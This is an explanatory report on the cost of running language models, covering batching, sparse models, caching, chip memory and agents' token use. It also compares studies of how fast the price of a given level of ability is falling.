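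The full version at first failed this test, because it implied that nobody could serve Llama 3 70B at that speed and price, even in 8-bit form. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding (explained below) or something similar, and with that assumption the model matched the data. The assumption is plausible, but it was chosen partly to fit market data, as α was. The check is good evidence that the estimates are right within about a factor of two, but we can infer little from it about today's closed models, whose designs are secret.

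### Doing less work for each token

**Sparse models.** Many recent models contain a large number of blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion parameters in use at a time, this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 18. Memory reading falls just as much for a single user, but less for a batch, because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, chosen at random, a batch of b tokens needs this share of them:

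1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

When s is 32, eight users need 22% of the experts and 64 users need 87%, so with 64 users the chips are again reading nearly the whole model. A provider of DeepSeek-V3 would need a batch about 18 times as large as for an ordinary model before arithmetic became the limit. This explains why DeepSeek-V3 costs four times as much as Llama 3 70B at a similar speed in Erdil's table, although it uses about half as many parameters for each token. It is still cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B and about twice as fast.

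**Lower precision.** Storing each parameter in fewer bits leaves less data to read and more memory for attention data. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs 70 cents per million tokens at 16 bits, 37 cents at 8 and 23 cents at 4, and runs faster at each step. The second halving saves less than the first (38% versus 47%), partly because Erdil kept the model's intermediate results at 16 bits. With long contexts, shrinking the parameters helps little unless the provider also compresses the attention data, and rounding either too coarsely makes the answers worse. The savings are largest when a smaller format lets the model fit on a single chip or server.

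In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Since reading the parameters takes most of the time, checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one. The large model accepts or rejects each draft token by comparing the probabilities that the two models gave it. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft. It chooses the replacement so that the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself.

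If the large model accepts each token with probability r, a draft of k tokens yields this many tokens per pass on average:

(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

At an acceptance rate of 80%, a draft of four tokens yields about 3 tokens and a draft of eight yields about 4.2. No draft, however long, can yield more than 5.

In Erdil's estimates, the main benefit of speculative decoding is speed. Llama 3 70B goes from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost, and Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 at a 12% higher cost. Epoch AI estimates that current methods triple the rate of generating tokens at a given batch size. Total output increases by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because drafting doesn't help with reading prompts. Drafting also stops helping once the batch is so large that arithmetic limits the speed, since each rejected token then uses computation that could have served another user.

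### Reusing and postponing work

A provider that caches the attention data from an earlier request can skip the reading stage for any opening text the next prompt shares with that request. This matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps and resend the whole history at each one. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent on several kinds of chip. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had about 88,000 input tokens and the median answer had 413. Without caching, the chips would have spent most of their time rereading earlier text.

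The savings depend on having enough memory to hold the data. On a server with Nvidia's B300 chips and 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. On the older B200, which has less memory, the share was 73% with 196 sessions. About another 20% came from slower memory elsewhere in the server.

The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested what happens when the chips' memory is too small. According to Nexithon Technologies, 60% of the prompt reading repeated work from earlier in the same session. When the server could also keep attention data on shared drives, it generated 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably shows the storage at its best.

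Caching avoids repeating the arithmetic of reading a prompt, but the chips still have to hold the attention data and read it for every token they write, so cached tokens are cheap but not free. Caching also makes average costs per token misleading. SemiAnalysis measured a cost of 4 cents per million tokens for GLM 5.3 on the coding sessions, but most of those tokens must have been cached input, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of output.

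Work that can wait is also cheaper. If a customer doesn't need an answer for several hours, the provider can run very large batches and use chips that would otherwise be idle. Quilici and colleagues suggest that a live service can take at most about five to ten seconds to produce the first token, so batch processing can use settings that a chatbot can't. Providers pass on some of the savings from caching and delayed processing as discounts.

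Larger batches stop saving money once arithmetic becomes the limit or the memory is full. In the example, going from 64 users to 300 would save another 18 cents per million tokens, but only if their contexts were very short. Waiting also suits agents poorly, because an hour's delay at each of 50 steps adds up to about two days.

### Low and irregular demand

The chip in the example costs $60 a day whether anyone uses it or not. With 64 users around the clock, it would generate 265 million tokens a day at 23 cents per million. At a tenth of that volume, the cost is $2.27 per million. A company that rents the chip for itself and needs only a million tokens a day pays $60 per million. Anthropic charges $40 per million for output from Claude Fable 5.2, which is probably a much stronger model than the one the company runs on the chip.

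Low demand raises the cost per token even if the company can rent hardware by the minute, because there are too few simultaneous requests to form a large batch. If users together want 480 tokens per second and each receives 48, the batch can't exceed ten requests and the cost can't fall below $1.45 per million tokens. The effect is greater for sparse models because they need larger batches.

Irregular demand also raises the cost of a token. A provider whose busiest hour brings four times its average demand needs four times as many chips as it would under steady demand. Unless it finds other work for the idle chips, each token costs four times as much. Large providers can use quiet hours for batch processing, research or training.

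A customer with few requests avoids most of these costs by using a popular model through a shared service, which batches its requests with other customers'. Requests can share a reading of the parameters only if they use the same parameters, so a company that has fully retrained its own copy of a model can batch only its own requests.

### Newer chips and the cost of memory

A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to its inference performance because memory matters so much. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, although the GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

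The factor of 25 comes from modelling, but a benchmark found a similar advantage. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 has a twentyfold advantage over the H100's generation of chips in a test of how many agents a system can support.

Part of the gain comes from linking more chips. According to the index, a chip of the same generation has about 1.9 times the capacity in a group of 72 that it has in a group of eight. A larger group can share one copy of the parameters across more chips, which leaves more room for attention data.

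More memory per chip also lowers the cost per token, as SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200, but 50% more memory and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic. At the same speed for each user, it generated up to 2.83 times as many tokens. It costs about 20% more to own and run, so in the best case each token cost less than half as much. SemiAnalysis attributes the result to the extra memory, which allowed a more efficient way of dividing the work.

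Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, across all AI chips, capacity for agents' work grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Most of that growth came from buying more chips, which doesn't make a token cheaper. Only the rise in inference capacity per unit of raw computing, about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6), can lower the cost per token, and by how much depends on what the newer chips cost.

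Memory is the largest part of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Given the uncertainty in component prices, the 63% figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. Spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

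These figures cover only the cost of making the chips. Epoch AI notes that they leave out networking, cooling, buildings and everything else a data centre needs. They also exclude the chip designer's profit, so memory makes up well below 63% of the cost of a token. But because memory is 63% of the cost of making a chip, a 10% rise in memory prices would add about 6% to that cost. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI thinks memory's share could rise further in 2026 if supplies tighten.

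## How the cost of a task grows with reasoning and agents

The cost of a task can rise while the price of a token falls, because newer models and agents often use many more tokens. If the price halves and the number of tokens grows fivefold, the task costs 2.5 times as much. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that answers to benchmark questions become about 5 times as long each year for reasoning models and 2.2 times as long for other models.

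### What multiplies the tokens

**Hidden reasoning.** Suppose a user sends Claude Fable 5.2 a 500-token prompt and receives a 300-token answer. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that costs 1.6 cents. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, an answer of the same length costs 21.6 cents. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on benchmarks. At that share, a request costs about 19 times as much as its prompt and visible answer would alone. The share is probably lower for tasks that produce long documents, since many benchmark answers are short.

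A system can try the same problem many times and keep an answer that passes a test. Each attempt costs about as much as the first, but later attempts solve fewer new problems because the remaining ones are harder. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives the example of AlphaCode, an early system for writing programs. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

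**Tool calls.** An agent uses other programs to do things like open a file or run a test. Each result stays in the agent's context, and the model reads it at every later step. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file at step 10 of 50, the model reads the file 40 times. The tools can also cost money, and in one METR experiment described below they cost far more than the tokens.

**Rereading.** Resending the history at each step adds up quickly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. With n steps that each add a tokens, the total is:

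a × n(n + 1) / 2

For this task, that comes to 2.55 million input tokens, although the final context holds only 100,000. The other 2.45 million are repeats. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached text, the repeats cost as much as 245,000 uncached tokens, and the whole input costs as much as 345,000.

| Steps | Final context | Input tokens processed | Input cost at $8 per million | With rereading at a tenth of the price |
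|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 | $0.88 | $0.23 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.55 million | $20.40 | $2.76 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | $80.80 | $9.52 |

Even with the discount, ten times as many steps cost about 41 times as much. Beyond 21 steps, rereading costs more than the new text does.

An agent can slow this growth by replacing its history with a summary, though it loses whatever the summary leaves out. If the agent in the 50-step example switched to a 5,000-token summary halfway through, it would save a little under a quarter of the discounted bill.

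### What agents spend in practice

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a multi-turn chat about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found a more even split of cost between input and output across 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five of the same problems. About 96% of the input came from the cache. Output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, while new input was 13.4% of the cost and cached input was 35.5%. These shares imply that a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a new input token, and an output token about five times as much. Input still made up nearly half the cost, so the two studies disagree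 less than it first appears. The split depends on both the share of input that is cached and the model's prices.

Smékal also tried giving the agent just the solution to apply. This cost 5% to 19% as much as giving it a full description of the problem, so most of the money normally goes on working out what to do.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on problems they all solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi-K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5.

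In Smékal's tests, the average run cost 11.7 cents at the lowest reasoning effort and 56.1 cents at the highest. On four of the five problems, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs across all effort levels combined. Its success rate on those problems was therefore at least 94% at the lowest effort, so the highest effort could have raised it by at most six percentage points, at nearly five times the average cost.

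These costs are hard to predict. The models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own token use, and one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. Smékal found that a single 11-cent trial run on a new problem reduced the typical error in predicting its cost under other settings from 161% to 36%. This helps a buyer who plans many similar runs, but for a single small task the trial costs as much as the task itself.

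### Cost per success

Cost per success is the expected spending needed to get one correct result, including failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c/p, or (c + h)/p when checking each attempt costs h. Both formulas assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. For GPT-5 in the GDPval study, inference alone cost $1.95 per success, but an $86 expert review of each attempt raised that to $222.

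The formula can make retries look better than they are. Suppose a model always solves half of a set of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, at $1 per attempt. The first round costs $100 and produces 50 successes, or $2 per success. Retrying the 50 failures adds $50 and no successes, which raises the cost to $3 per success. Someone relying on the average success rate of 50% would have expected half the retries to work.

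Erol and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating c/p, which they call cost-of-pass, separately for each question. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of questions, running each model repeatedly to estimate its success rate and cost. They also estimated what a human expert would charge for each question. For each model, they assumed the buyer would use whichever was cheaper, the model or the expert, and would pay the expert for any question the model couldn't solve. They then averaged the resulting costs.

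The table shows the average cost per question with the best model of each type.

| Questions | Small, cheap models | Large models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| Questions that test for social bias (BBQ) | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
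| Competition maths (MATH-500) | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME 2024) | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Erol and colleagues conclude that small models are the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for complex maths. The figures fit this pattern only roughly, because reasoning models also had the lowest cost on graduate-level science and school maths. The case for large models comes partly from a different comparison, in which the buyer can choose the cheapest model for each question. Adding large models to the choices cut the buyer's costs by 45% on the bias questions, by 33% on the science questions, and by almost nothing on the other questions.

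Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, didn't reduce the cost per success on any of the six sets. Three votes cost three times as much, so the success rate would have to triple to break even, which is impossible for a model that is already right more than a third of the time.

Voting can still be worth the cost when errors are expensive. If one answer costs one cent and voting among three answers raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, the extra two cents are worth spending when an error costs more than about 67 cents.

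### Where extra reasoning pays

Wani and colleagues at Lenovo compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones in 151 benchmark runs. They divided the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the ratio of the reasoning model's output tokens to the non-reasoning model's. A model that gains five points with five times as many tokens scores 1, which they treat as the break-even point.

On average, reasoning scored above 1 on these benchmarks:

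- AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems
- LiveCodeBench, a programming test
- IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions

It scored poorly on MMLU-Pro, which covers academic knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond. Wani and colleagues argue that reasoning helps when each step depends on earlier ones, but can't supply missing facts. They also note that non-reasoning models already did well on some tests, which left little room for improvement. The averages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

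The weak result for GPQA seems to conflict with the low costs that Erol and colleagues found for reasoning models on the same test. Part of the difference is that the two groups value accuracy differently. In Erol and colleagues' analysis, another correct answer can save an expert's fee, which would pay for many extra tokens, while Wani and colleagues use the same break-even point for every test. The two studies also used different models.

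Reasoning also has diminishing returns. Wani and colleagues report the results of switching a model from a lower effort setting to a higher one. Dividing the change in accuracy by their score for the switch gives the approximate increase in tokens. The last column shows how much avoiding an error must be worth to justify the switch, assuming that an answer at the lower setting costs one cent and that cost rises in proportion to output length.

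| Model and test | Change in accuracy | Increase in tokens | Value needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 points | 1.6 times | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | +2.3 points | 2.3 times | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | +1.5 points | 5.9 times | $3.24 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | −0.5 points | 3.3 times | never worthwhile |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | −1.7 points | 2.7 times | never worthwhile |

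Some of these changes in accuracy could be noise. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so 2.3 points is less than one question in a single run. The increases in tokens are much larger, and the buyer pays for them whether or not accuracy improves. At the assumed price, none of these moves would be worth the extra cost for tasks worth a few cents each.

### Ord's case that progress depends on inference

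In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the improvement from reasoning models comes mostly from spending more on each use. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which could make them more accurate at a given answer length or teach them to make good use of longer answers. Better training is a fixed cost, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

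Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that Anthropic probably built it from. The reasoning model's accuracy rose steadily as its answers grew longer, so Ord could estimate its accuracy if its answers were only as long as the older model's. Any advantage that remained at equal length came from better training, and the rest of the advantage came from writing longer answers.

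| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and Ord notes that the trend line for the AIME problems can't stay straight as accuracy approaches 100%. With other ways of drawing that line, longer answers still accounted for most of the improvement.

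Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) extends the argument to long tasks. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the agent completes half the time. Ord used a METR chart of how this horizon grew with spending, and divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord argues that if this continued, agents would be too expensive for many tasks when they first became able to do them, and practical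 use would fall further and further behind the headline trend in task length.

The upward trend is weak evidence, as Ord partly acknowledges, because the chart covers few models and METR estimated the prices of the most expensive ones from the prices of o1, an older model.

Dividing a budget by a time horizon can also overstate the cost. Suppose an agent with a $20 limit per task completes some four-hour tasks, which raises its estimated time horizon to two hours. Ord's method gives a cost of $10 an hour, even if the agent typically spends only $2 on a two-hour task.

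Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that if an agent takes on a task ten times as long and spends ten times as much, its cost as a share of human pay hasn't changed. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 followed this pattern, but it illustrates the idea with invented data. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so the disagreement is about whether that cost is rising.

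### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain responded to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that hard tasks can be expensive at first. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, so the burden may not last.

One of Denain's examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold because each token was more expensive, but that rate is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

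Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, and concludes that it scales "surprisingly poorly". Denain also questions this estimate, because it relies heavily on a chart from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on one axis, and because training methods have probably improved since.

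Ord and Denain could both be right, because Ord is asking about the newest abilities and Denain about existing ones. Practical use will keep falling further behind the newest abilities only if the cost of the best agents at release keeps rising relative to human pay. Denain's reply holds only if prices keep falling and the cheaper models work as well on real tasks as they do on benchmarks. Denain says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that there may be a minimum size for a capable agent.

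If costs fall 5 to 10 times a year, o3's cost of $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months, a short delay for professional work. But a use worth only a hundredth of the initial cost would not become affordable for two to three years. If the initial cost also doubled each year relative to human pay, each year's new abilities would take four or five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's.

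### Agents compared with human pay in 2026

Agents cost far less than people on short programming tasks. At $120 an hour, five minutes of an engineer's time costs $10, while Smékal's runs averaged 56 cents even at the highest effort. That average excludes the cost of reviewing the agent's work, which could easily exceed 56 cents.

Agents compare less favourably with humans on long, open-ended work. In *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), METR looked for the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. In its tests, agents tended to be better value below that budget and humans above it.

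The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, as volunteers had been doing in a public competition since 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300.

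The result depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human labor, the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 is $120. If it takes $10,000, the budget is $14,400. METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low, which would make the agents look worse than they should. But the competition's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's.

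Cheaper tokens would have made little difference. Experiments on rented chips accounted for about 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs, so free tokens would have cut the bill for those runs by at most about 30%. METR also expects that lower costs would not change the break-even budgets much, because the agents' progress slowed so sharply as they spent more.

A better model could change the result by finding improvements that these agents missed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

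## How fast the price of a given level of ability falls

When AI is too expensive for a task, the buyer can wait for a cheaper model that does the job equally well. The length of the wait depends on how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. Estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 900, mostly because researchers measured different things over different periods.

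### Measuring the price of a fixed score

Researchers usually choose a benchmark and a score, find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of its price over time. The slope gives the factor k by which the price falls each year, so a price P falls to P ÷ k^t after t years.

Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in March 2025. It used list prices per million tokens, weighting input and output three to one. One series tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Each row below shows a new lowest price for a model with at least that score.

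| Date | Cheapest model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, but the actual price fell much less steadily. Until May 2024 it fell at a rate of about 130-fold a year, and then it hardly changed for seven months. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 26-fold a year.

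### How the test and the dates change the answer

The price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen at a different rate on each test. The rates below, except for the figure of 40, come from the start and end points of Epoch AI's fitted lines.

| Test | Last record low | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | $0.18, February 2025 | about 16 times |
| HumanEval (programming) | $0.10, July 2024 | about 37 times |
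| GPQA Diamond (science) | $0.12, December 2024 | 40 times |
| MATH, hardest level | $0.12, December 2024 | about 73 times |
| Chatbot Arena (human preference) | $0.07, October 2024 | about 76 times |

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The 900 figure is for matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions. It is based on four prices between May and December 2024, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12. That is a factor of about 60 in seven months, and 900 is roughly what the fitted trend would give over a full year.

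Epoch AI warned that the fastest price declines all began after January 2024 and might not last. When it excluded models from before that date, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

Part of the reason may be that prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given score at first falls at a rate equivalent to a factor of 75 a year, but two years later the rate is only a factor of 4.7 a year. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A trend that covers only the first few months of a new ability therefore includes only the steepest part of the decline. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Epoch AI's rates of decline also rose for levels that models had reached before 2024.

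### Counting the cost of the whole test

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study because they use many more tokens than other models. For six of its trends, it also calculated how fast the cost of running the whole test fell. The largest difference was in a trend where the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year, while the cost of running the test fell by a factor of 200 a year.

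Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models and multiplied each model's token counts by its prices. They took the token counts from Epoch AI and recovered old prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

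The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which accounts for the 100% limit on scores. The coefficient c measures how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. The main results use only best-value models, which are those that had no earlier model both cheaper and more accurate.

| Test | Fall per year, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
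| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost rose. The rate still varies greatly with the GPQA score, with the cost falling by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

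They give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's: they counted tokens, studied a later period, and had almost ten times as many models per test. Counting tokens probably explains less than the other two, because some studies that count the whole cost still find very fast declines.

The WeirdML benchmark consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks for which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task, and the later Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about 0.14 cents. Across all scores, the cost of reaching a given score fell by half about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or by a factor of about 65 per year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give yearly factors of 33 to 146.

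Short data series can't support a precise annual rate. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, has only about a year of data, and the same choice of fitting method changes the estimated fall in price from a factor of about 30 a year to more than 3,000.

### Measurements that run into 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), Epoch AI's newest measurement, covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score on them has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye give yearly factors of 7 to 10 for games and 16 to 19 for maths.

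The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. It fell by a factor of about 80 per year, much faster than the average.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the software company CatalystNeuro, describes a similarly fast fall. In August 2026, the company calculated from measured costs per task that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

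Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by averaging over the whole market. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability and matched it to 21,024 list prices. The price index comes from this regression:

log(price per token) = a + b × capability + an effect for each month

The monthly effects show how the price of a model of constant capability would have changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7. All of the fall came in 2025. The estimated price rose slightly from January to July 2026, although the margin of error includes a fall.

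Nearly all of the decline came from new models, which offered more ability at similar prices. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell only 7% a year. Half of the change in the index occurred in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the panel in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. Starting the index one month later, after the February drop, reduces the decline from 40% to 35% a year.

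| Source | Period | Measure | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | price per token, cheapest model | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| WeirdML data | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | cost per task, cheapest model | about 65 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | cost of the test, best-value models | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | 2023 to mid-2026 | cost of reaching a score, cheapest model | 13 times |
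| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | cost per task | about 30 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | price per token, whole market | 1.7 times |

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between Zhu and Roodman. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for the median level of January 2025 and by a factor of 2.3 for the level needed to be in the top quarter of models, both still far less than 13.

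The number of tokens probably explains another part of the difference. A new model that answers in fewer tokens lowers the cost per question but not the price per token, which is what Zhu measures. A model must also do well across many benchmarks to count as capable on Zhu's scale, whereas Roodman's method needs only one good score.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the figure of 13.

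The models people use may have become cheaper faster than the market as a whole. Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price of 56 models with usage records from one marketplace fell by a factor of 7 during 2025, or about 22 when heavily used models counted for more. This is a small sample from a single year. Both Zhu's and Roodman's figures predate the models released in October and November 2026.

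### Why the price falls

Gundlach and colleagues split the price decline into three factors that multiply together. For hardware, they used an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of serving them. They divided the open-weight decline by the hardware factor to get what they call algorithmic progress, then divided the decline for all models by the open-weight decline to get the effect of competition.

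| Factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall per year | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithmic progress is nearly the same on both tests, but the estimate for competition is much less reliable. On GPQA, open-weight prices could have fallen by a factor of 2.2 to 9.6 a year, so competition may have had no effect. If closed models improved faster for technical reasons, that would also appear in the table as competition.

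Other evidence also suggests that hardware plays a small role in the fall in prices. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, better chips alone would take almost six years to cut prices tenfold.

Algorithmic progress includes distillation and methods that serve each token with less work, which Denain cited in a reply to Ord for Epoch AI. Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

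An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divides these improvements into those that reduce the number of parameters a model must use to reach a given score and those that reduce the price of running each parameter. It compared old and new open-weight models at prices from mid-2025, when hosts could run all of them on the same hardware. At those prices, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 3 to 12 a year, depending on the method.

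The same analysis found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. If that continues, the cost of tasks that involve much reading and little writing, such as sorting messages, will fall faster than the cost of producing long documents.

How long the decline can last depends on its causes. Competition can push prices down only to the cost of serving the model, and further cuts have to come from better technology. The analysis attributed much of the fastest decline, at 100 times a year or more, to competition and other market forces. By 2025, the overall decline already seemed to be slowing towards the open-weight trend.

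### Tuned benchmarks, subsidies and useful work

A small model may score well because its developer trained it on the test questions or on very similar ones. Epoch AI acknowledged this risk. Nine of its 21 price trends end with Microsoft's Phi 4, so if that small model is less useful than its scores suggest, all nine trends are too steep. Denain later said the 2025 study was probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem.

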